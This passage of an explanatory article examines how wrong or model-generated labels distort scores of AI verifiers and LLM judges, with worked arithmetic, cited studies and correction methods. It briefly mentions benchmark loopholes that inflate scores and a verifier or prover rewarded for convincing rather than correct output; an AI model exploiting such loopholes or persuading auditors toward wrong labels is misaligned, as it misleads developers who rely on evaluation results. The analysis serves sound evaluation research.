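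Faults of both kinds occur in published benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi report on an audit of five formal benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings. Some faults inflate scores, such as vacuously true statements and loopholes in the software that runs the tests, while unprovable statements deflate them. The number of findings is not the number of faulty problems, since one problem can have several findings and some may be trivial. A machine proved 398 of the findings, about 8%, so those can't be differences of opinion, as most faults in an ordinary answer key could be.

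An advantage of formal benchmarks is that a statement can be proved broken. If the conditions contradict each other, Lean can derive the contradiction. If a statement is false, a model may be able to prove its negation. But a consistent, provable statement can still differ from the original problem, so a person has to read both.

This matters most for unanswered questions, which have no answer key to audit. Ansari and colleagues cite several recent claims to have solved such questions, including a Lean proof by a system called Aristotle that settles a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and an OpenAI manuscript on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Anyone checking a manuscript written in ordinary mathematical language has to judge the argument itself, which Epoch AI calls extremely labour-intensive.

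Epoch AI built a set of 68 Erdős problems that Lean can check. For 50 of them, it used statements from Formal Conjectures, a Google project that translates open conjectures into Lean. It had an AI system translate the other 18. Epoch AI describes these as fairly simple and says they have passed an initial review, but that its staff are not Lean experts and there may be errors.

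## Testing a verifier against imperfect labels

Every wrong label in a test set either penalises a correct verdict or rewards a wrong one. Suppose a verifier judges a share $a$ of the test solutions correctly, and a share $e$ of the labels is wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the verdicts match the labels at rate

$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

The first term counts solutions on which the verifier and the label are both right. The second counts those on which both are wrong, because two wrong labels must match when only two labels are possible. If 5% of labels are wrong, a perfect verifier scores 95%, and verifiers with true accuracies of 92% and 80% score 87.8% and 77%. Independent label errors shrink the gap between any two verifiers to $1-2e$ of its true size, which is 90% here, so the test is less sensitive but still ranks the verifiers in the same order.

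### When a verifier repeats the label errors

Real errors are often not independent. If an annotator and a verifier share the wrong rule about discounts from the shirt problem, the test counts the verifier's mistake as a success. If $d$ is the verifier's true error rate and $c$ is the share of solutions on which the verifier and the label are both wrong, the score is

$$1-d-e+2c$$

Take 100 solutions with five wrong labels. One verifier makes no errors. Another repeats all five wrong labels and makes three more errors:

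| | Perfect verifier | Flawed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 100% | 92% |
| Matches wrong labels | 0 | 5 |
| Errs on correctly labelled solutions | 0 | 3 |
| Measured score | 95% | 97% |

The flawed verifier scores two points higher. A verifier can score above $1-e$ only if more than half of its errors fall on wrongly labelled solutions. A developer who knows $e$ can therefore spot the problem when the score is above $1-e$, but would miss it at a lower score.

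If a model supplies the labels, the ranking of verifiers can reverse completely. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove this for systems that choose between two answers and are right wherever the labelling model is right. Suppose the labelling model is right on 84 of 100 solutions. A verifier that is right on those 84 and six others disagrees with the labels on the six, so it scores 94%. One that is right on the 84 and 11 others scores 89%, and a perfect one scores 84%, so the score falls as the verifier improves. In practice, better models still get some answers wrong that the labelling model gets right. When they used answers from Llama-3-70B to grade ten leading models on MMLU, the order changed a lot but did not fully reverse.

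Label errors can also mislead a developer who is choosing between two sets of probabilities. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* compares a model's stated confidence in its answers with alternative confidence rules, mostly recalibrated versions of it. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and a label of 1 or 0, so lower is better. On 141 answers, the alternatives scored 0.239 better than the original confidence with labels from exact text matching, but 0.103 worse with human labels. Text matching had marked 48 of the 115 correct answers wrong and none of the 26 wrong answers correct, so all its errors gave lower confidence a better score.

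One of those correct answers had an original confidence of 1.00 and a recalibrated confidence of 0.72. If it is labelled "correct", the squared gaps between confidence and label are 0 and about 0.08. If it is wrongly labelled "incorrect", they are 1 and about 0.52, so the recalibrated confidence looks better. A wrong label can change the comparison only where the two rules give different probabilities, because otherwise it affects both equally. On 144 fresh answers, human labels again favoured the original confidence, but by only 0.017, which could be chance.

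### How cleaning changed one ranking

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers that judge whether a document supports a statement, both before and after correcting the labels. They collected 1,749 examples from 14 public datasets and had four language models judge them all. If any model disagreed with the human label, language models ran three further checks on its reasoning. Two researchers then read each of the 344 examples that passed all three checks.

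The researchers found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the collection) and 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%). The model was at fault in the other 68 examples they checked. Many of the ambiguous cases depended on missing context or outside knowledge. In one dataset, for example, the task was to decide whether an article about "United" supported a statement about the "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United. The two readers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the examples, so the researchers reviewed many of the disagreements again.

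The researchers then corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples. The table gives the top five verifiers' macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to both labels:

| Verifier | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning version | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
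| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning version | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

MiniCheck is a small model that its developers trained specifically for this task. It fell to fifth place after the cleaning, but finished only half a point behind fourth. Its drop in rank is less informative than its change relative to o1, which it led by 0.7 points before the cleaning and trailed by 4.2 afterwards. A developer choosing between a cheap specialised verifier and a large general one could easily have made a different decision with the cleaned labels.

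On the ambiguous examples alone, MiniCheck matched the original labels best, scoring 30.9 compared with 9.4 for o1, so part of its original lead came from examples with no clear right answer. All these scores are low because Seo and colleagues found the examples by looking for cases where models disagreed with the labels. They suspect that the datasets follow different conventions for borderline cases. MiniCheck may have fitted those conventions better because its developers also compiled the collection that supplied 11 of the 14 datasets.

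The counts of wrong and ambiguous labels are minimums, because people re-read an example only if a model's verdict had differed from its label. The group left the four screening models out of the ranking to avoid favouring them, but it kept related models such as o1, which OpenAI made along with two of the four screeners. If o1 tends to make the same mistakes as those two, the cleaned labels may still give it a slight advantage.

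### When models help build the test

Suppose five labels in 100 are wrong, and the screening models would make two of the same mistakes. They flag the other three, and people correct them. Two wrong labels remain, so a perfect verifier scores 98%. A verifier that repeats both mistakes and makes one more has a true accuracy of 97% but scores 99%, so it still ranks above the perfect verifier even though screening removed most of the label errors.

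A stricter procedure keeps an example only if a committee of models agrees with its label. The committee's majority verdict would then score 100% on the finished test. A better verifier can't beat that, and it gets no credit for examples where it is right and the committee is wrong, because the procedure removes them.

Adding members to the committee helps less than their number suggests. If $n$ judges are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of their verdicts varies as much as the average of this many independent judges:

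$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. An unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only two.

*When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (Qi and Wang, 2026) makes a rare comparison between a test set that a committee approved and one that a person labelled independently. Qi and Wang trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, on yes-or-no questions it had apparently got wrong, such as whether a car is above a skateboard. The labels came from existing annotations of the photographs. One of the researchers examined 100 apparent failures and found that only 45 were clearly the model's errors. Another 37 had wrong labels, and 18 were ambiguous.

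To filter the failures, a committee of three other models answered each question without seeing its label. The researchers kept a pair of questions only if the majority answers matched both labels. On 100 failures that a researcher had examined, this removed 36 of the 37 wrong labels, but also 15 of the 45 real errors. A committee can therefore remove wrong labels and still distort a test by dropping questions that are difficult for its models. The filter may do worse on other failures, since the researchers had used the same 100 to set up the committee.

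They then trained one copy of the model on approved failures and another on unfiltered ones, and tested both in two ways. One test set contained only approved failures that neither copy had trained on. For the other, the researchers sampled questions whether or not the model had failed them, and one researcher labelled 747 pairs without seeing the stored labels or any model's answers. The scores are percentages of pairs with both answers correct:

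| Model | Approved failures | Independent test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0 | 87.4 |
| Trained on unfiltered failures | 76.0 | 80.8 |
| Trained on approved failures | 82.8 | 92.4 |

The approved test understated the benefit of training on approved data. The gap between the two trained models was 6.8 points on that test and 11.6 on the independent test. The model trained on unfiltered failures scored much higher than the original on the approved test, even though it had become worse. Its accuracy on negated questions about absent objects, such as "Is there no toaster?", fell from 88.0% to 4.0%.

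The model trained on approved failures also got worse on the independent test, where its negation accuracy fell from 88.7% to 79.7%, even though it corrected 88.9% of the approved negation failures. The approved test couldn't show this drop because it was made up of past failures and contained almost nothing the model used to get right. Many of its answers could also be guessed from the wording, since simple classifiers without access to the photographs got 73.2% of the approved pairs right. Given these two problems, the committee probably isn't the main reason the approved test missed the drop.

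The independent test also has weaknesses, since only one person labelled it and the researchers dropped questions that person couldn't answer. Even so, a few hundred pairs were enough to reveal a failure that did not show up on five larger development benchmarks. The equivalent for a verifier would be a random sample of solutions that people label without help from models, used alongside any larger set that models help to build.

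### Letting a verifier contest a label

Another approach, audit-then-score, lets a verifier challenge the labels before it is scored. A verifier that disagrees with a label submits its reasons, and an auditor decides whether to change the label. Any change applies to every verifier.

In the example with five wrong labels, a perfect verifier would contest all five. If the auditor agrees each time, the perfect verifier's score rises from 95% to 100% and the flawed verifier's falls from 97% to 92%, so the perfect verifier correctly ranks higher. Auditing contested labels also directs expensive expert attention to the labels most likely to be wrong.

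The outcome depends on which verifiers take part. If only the flawed verifier does, it contests the three labels it disagrees with, all of which are correct, and does not contest the five wrong ones. A careful auditor rejects the objections, so the flawed verifier still scores 97%. If its arguments persuade the auditor, the test then has eight wrong labels, the flawed verifier scores 100%, and a perfect one scores 92%. In that case the procedure rewards objections for being convincing, much as rewarding a prover only for a verifier's approval teaches it to produce convincing solutions.

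A developer can reduce these risks by having auditors solve the problem before they read the objection, and by hiding which verdict is the stored label. Nahum and colleagues used a similar precaution when they settled disputes between models and human annotators. Auditors should also review a random sample of uncontested labels, because errors that the verifier shares with the labels remain there. If the auditor is also a model, it may share the objecting verifier's mistakes and therefore confirm them.

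### What statistics can repair

If label errors are independent of a verifier's errors and the developer knows how common they are, arithmetic can undo their effect. Solving the first formula in this section for true accuracy, with $m$ as the measured score, gives

$$a=\frac{m-e}{1-2e}$$

When 5% of labels are wrong, the formula correctly converts a score of 87.8% to 92%. But it converts the flawed verifier's 97% to 102%, which is impossible. The formula fails because that verifier's errors coincide with the label errors. If the verifier's score had been lower, the formula would have given a wrong answer that looked plausible.

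A similar correction works for a judge that grades a generator's solutions. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies a formula from 1978 that recovers the true share of correct solutions from the share that the judge accepts:

$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{share accepted}-\text{false-positive rate}}{J}$$

The labeller in the first section accepted 48 of 100 solutions, with a false-positive rate of 20% and a J of 0.7. The formula gives (0.48 − 0.20) / 0.7 = 0.40, which matches the 40 solutions that were correct. Because the formula divides by J, it magnifies mistakes when the judge is poor. If the developer's estimate of the false-positive rate is one percentage point too high, the answer changes by less than a point. If J were 0.1 and the same share of solutions were correct, the answer would change by six or seven points.

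Fiedler found that the correction can make a comparison much worse. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and its uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. Another method, which measured the judge's errors on each model separately and gave a poor judge less weight, put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, about three times its true lead.

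Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and reporting the difference. A difference is a warning sign, but its absence doesn't guarantee that a shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the two J values were statistically compatible with being equal, but the shared correction still produced a clear difference between models that were practically tied. The same danger applies to testing verifiers, because one label error rate can't correct the scores of two verifiers if only one of them repeats the label errors.

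Some biases can't be corrected without outside information. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) considers judges that choose the better of two answers and tend to prefer elaborate ones. If elaborate answers keep winning, either they are better or the judge favors elaboration. The usual statistical model can't distinguish these explanations, because adding an amount to every elaborate answer's quality and subtracting it from the judge's preference for elaboration leaves every predicted outcome unchanged. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help. The researchers could separate quality from bias only by using trusted labels or by showing the judge the same content in plain and elaborate forms.

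#### How many true labels a judge can save

A developer with some true labels can correct even for shared errors, using a method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a verifier scores 88% against a judge's labels on 10,000 solutions. On a random 200 of these that people have also labelled, it scores 87% against the judge and 91% against the people. The judge's labels understate the verifier's accuracy by four points on the smaller set, so the developer adds four points to 88% and estimates 92%. This works whatever the errors have in common, because the comparison measures their combined effect on this verifier's score. The same 200 human labels can also be used to test other verifiers on the same solutions.

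The judge's labels make the estimate more precise, so the developer needs fewer true labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that this number falls by at most half if the judge is no more accurate than the system under test. Suppose a verifier and a judge are each right on 90 of 100 solutions and never wrong on the same one, which is the best case for two systems this accurate. They are both right on the 80 solutions where they agree, and each is right on 10 of the 20 where they disagree.

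The number of true labels needed is proportional to the variance, which measures the uncertainty about whether a randomly chosen verdict is right. Without the judge, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the judge, the 80 agreements carry no uncertainty and the 20 disagreements are as uncertain as a coin toss, so the variance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. Each true label is then as informative as 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the judge were right on 98 solutions, there would be only 12 disagreements, and the verifier would be wrong on ten of them. The variance would fall to about 0.017, and each true label would be as informative as 5.4 without the judge.

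A general argument leads to the same limit. Let $b$ be the verifier's accuracy. Someone who always guesses that its verdict is right succeeds at rate $b$, and a judge with accuracy of at most $b$ can't improve on that guess. Now split the verdicts into those the judge agrees with and those it disagrees with. If a share $r$ of a group is right, the variance within the group is $r(1-r)$, which is at least half the smaller of $r$ and $1-r$. Over both groups, those smaller shares average $1-b$, since that is the error rate of the best available guess. The remaining variance is therefore at least $(1-b)/2$. It was $b(1-b)$ at the start, so the fraction that remains is at least

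$$\frac{(1-b)/2}{b(1-b)}=\frac{1}{2b}\ge\frac12$$

The result assumes that people label a random sample, that the estimate is right on average, and that the judge's accuracy lies between 50% and the verifier's. It applies to yes-or-no judgements, though Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for probabilities under the correction method described above. In their experiments with yes-or-no judgements, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B, and was often well below two.

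The limit doesn't apply if judging is much easier than the original task or if a more accurate specialised judge exists. A developer might also do somewhat better by sampling different kinds of solutions separately. But true labels are hardest to replace when someone is testing the best available verifier, because no better judge is available.

### Whether the verifier found the flaw

Even a correct label doesn't record why a solution fails. A verifier could reject the kennel solution that ends in 49 on the false premise that a week has five days. The verdict would match the label, but the criticism wouldn't help anyone fix the solution, and the verifier might accept another solution with the same error.

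*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets built to test for this, covering medicine, science, mathematics, programming, and a mixed set of questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. Each contains long solutions or arguments, with experts' notes on what is wrong with the flawed ones. Many of the flaws began as errors GPT-4 inserted on request. For the science questions, 20 specialists, 17 with doctorates, reviewed these drafts and rewrote most of them to make the errors harder to spot. In the medical dataset, the flaws were GPT-4's genuine mistakes.

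A verifier has to decide whether a solution is correct and then identify the error. A Claude model compares its explanation with the expert's, so this test also relies partly on a model's judgement. These are the best results that Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) report in a later version of the paper:

| Material | Verdicts (F1) | Flaws identified | Flaws identified, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
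| Medical answers | 0.94 | 80.4% | 34.4% (one clinician) |
| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 76.8% | 59.6% (programmers) |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 86.6% | 86.7% (one expert) |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 81.9% | 84.6% (three clinicians' majority) |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69.1% | 78.5% (o3 with the solutions) |
| University mathematics and science | 0.87 | 87.4% | 90.5% (o3 with the solutions) |

F1 combines precision and recall, so the first column of figures can't be compared directly with the percentages, but the models do rank differently on the two tasks. On the science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as good as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it identified fewer of the actual errors. A test that used only correctness labels would have shown little difference between the three.

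The comparison figures in the last two rows come from o3, not people. The researchers gave o3 both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to find the first error. It still disagreed with the experts on about a fifth of the science questions, so some of the disagreement probably reflects unclear flaws.

The medical comparison involves a person, but it isn't good evidence that models have surpassed doctors. The researchers mostly chose questions on which GPT-4 had disagreed with the official answer, which also tends to select questions whose official answers are wrong. Individual clinicians agreed with the official answers only 51% to 59% of the time, despite spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. Most of them worked in Britain, while the questions follow American practice. The researchers excluded 97 of the 319 questions from the main results because neither of the two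 clinicians chose the official answer.

#### Checking or solving again

A verifier can also get every label right by solving the problem again instead of examining the reasoning, and Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers tend to do this. Labels that record only whether the final answer is correct can't reveal it. Suppose 50 of 100 solutions have the right answer, but five of those reach it through faulty reasoning. A verifier that solves every problem and compares answers scores 100% against these labels, while one that correctly rejects the five scores 95%. If the labels recorded whether the reasoning was valid, the scores would be reversed.

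The most relevant part of *FindTheFlaws* uses arguments about whether a program works. Annotators found flaws in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right conclusion. Checking whether the program works would not reveal these flaws, so a verifier has to check the reasoning. The best model identified the flaw in 40.1% of these flawed arguments, compared with 76.8% of flawed arguments in the main programming test.

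We would expect this drop if models relied on re-solving, but it doesn't prove that they do. The human experts' rate also fell by more than half, from 59.6% to 26.4%. Recchia and colleagues note that people and models both overlooked subtle errors in arguments with the right conclusion, and that programmers often disagreed about what the flaw was. A cleaner test would be to take one correct solution, change a single step without changing the final answer, and record whether the verifier's verdict changes. Experts would have less to disagree about because the label would concern a known edit.

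### Scores for newer generators

A verifier's score also depends on which generators produced the solutions it judged. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how well trained judges evaluate solutions from newer generators. They used DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 competition-style mathematics problems with stored answers. Four older or smaller generators solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and five newer or larger ones solved 42% to 50%. The judge had to pick the correct solution from a pair by the same generator, regardless of their order.

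The researchers trained each of three models in three ways on solutions from the weaker, older generators. All nine judges did worse on solutions from the stronger, newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The judges may have learned patterns that suit the older generators, or the newer generators' mistakes may be harder to detect, as Zhou and colleagues found for untrained judges.

Retraining helps separate the effect of outdated training from that of harder material. Judges trained on the stronger generators' solutions did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on those solutions than judges trained on the weaker generators' solutions. The average loss was 3.6 points and the average gain from retraining was 4.1, so outdated training can account for most of the typical decline. But one judge lost 4.1 points and regained only 0.3, which suggests that its new material was harder. Judges trained on newer solutions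 still judged older ones fairly well, scoring between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than the older judges.

All these judges also did worse on problems that had not appeared in their training. A test of a trained verifier should therefore use unfamiliar problems and solutions from the generators it will face, and the developer should repeat the test when those generators change. Experts' labels on particular solutions are little help then, because a new generator writes new solutions. Stored answers are easier to reuse, since a checker can use them to label the new solutions within minutes. However, Singh and colleagues compared generators that solve at most half of their problems, and checkers reject more correct answers as generators get stronger. Before relying on the new scores, somebody has to read a sample of the rejected solutions.
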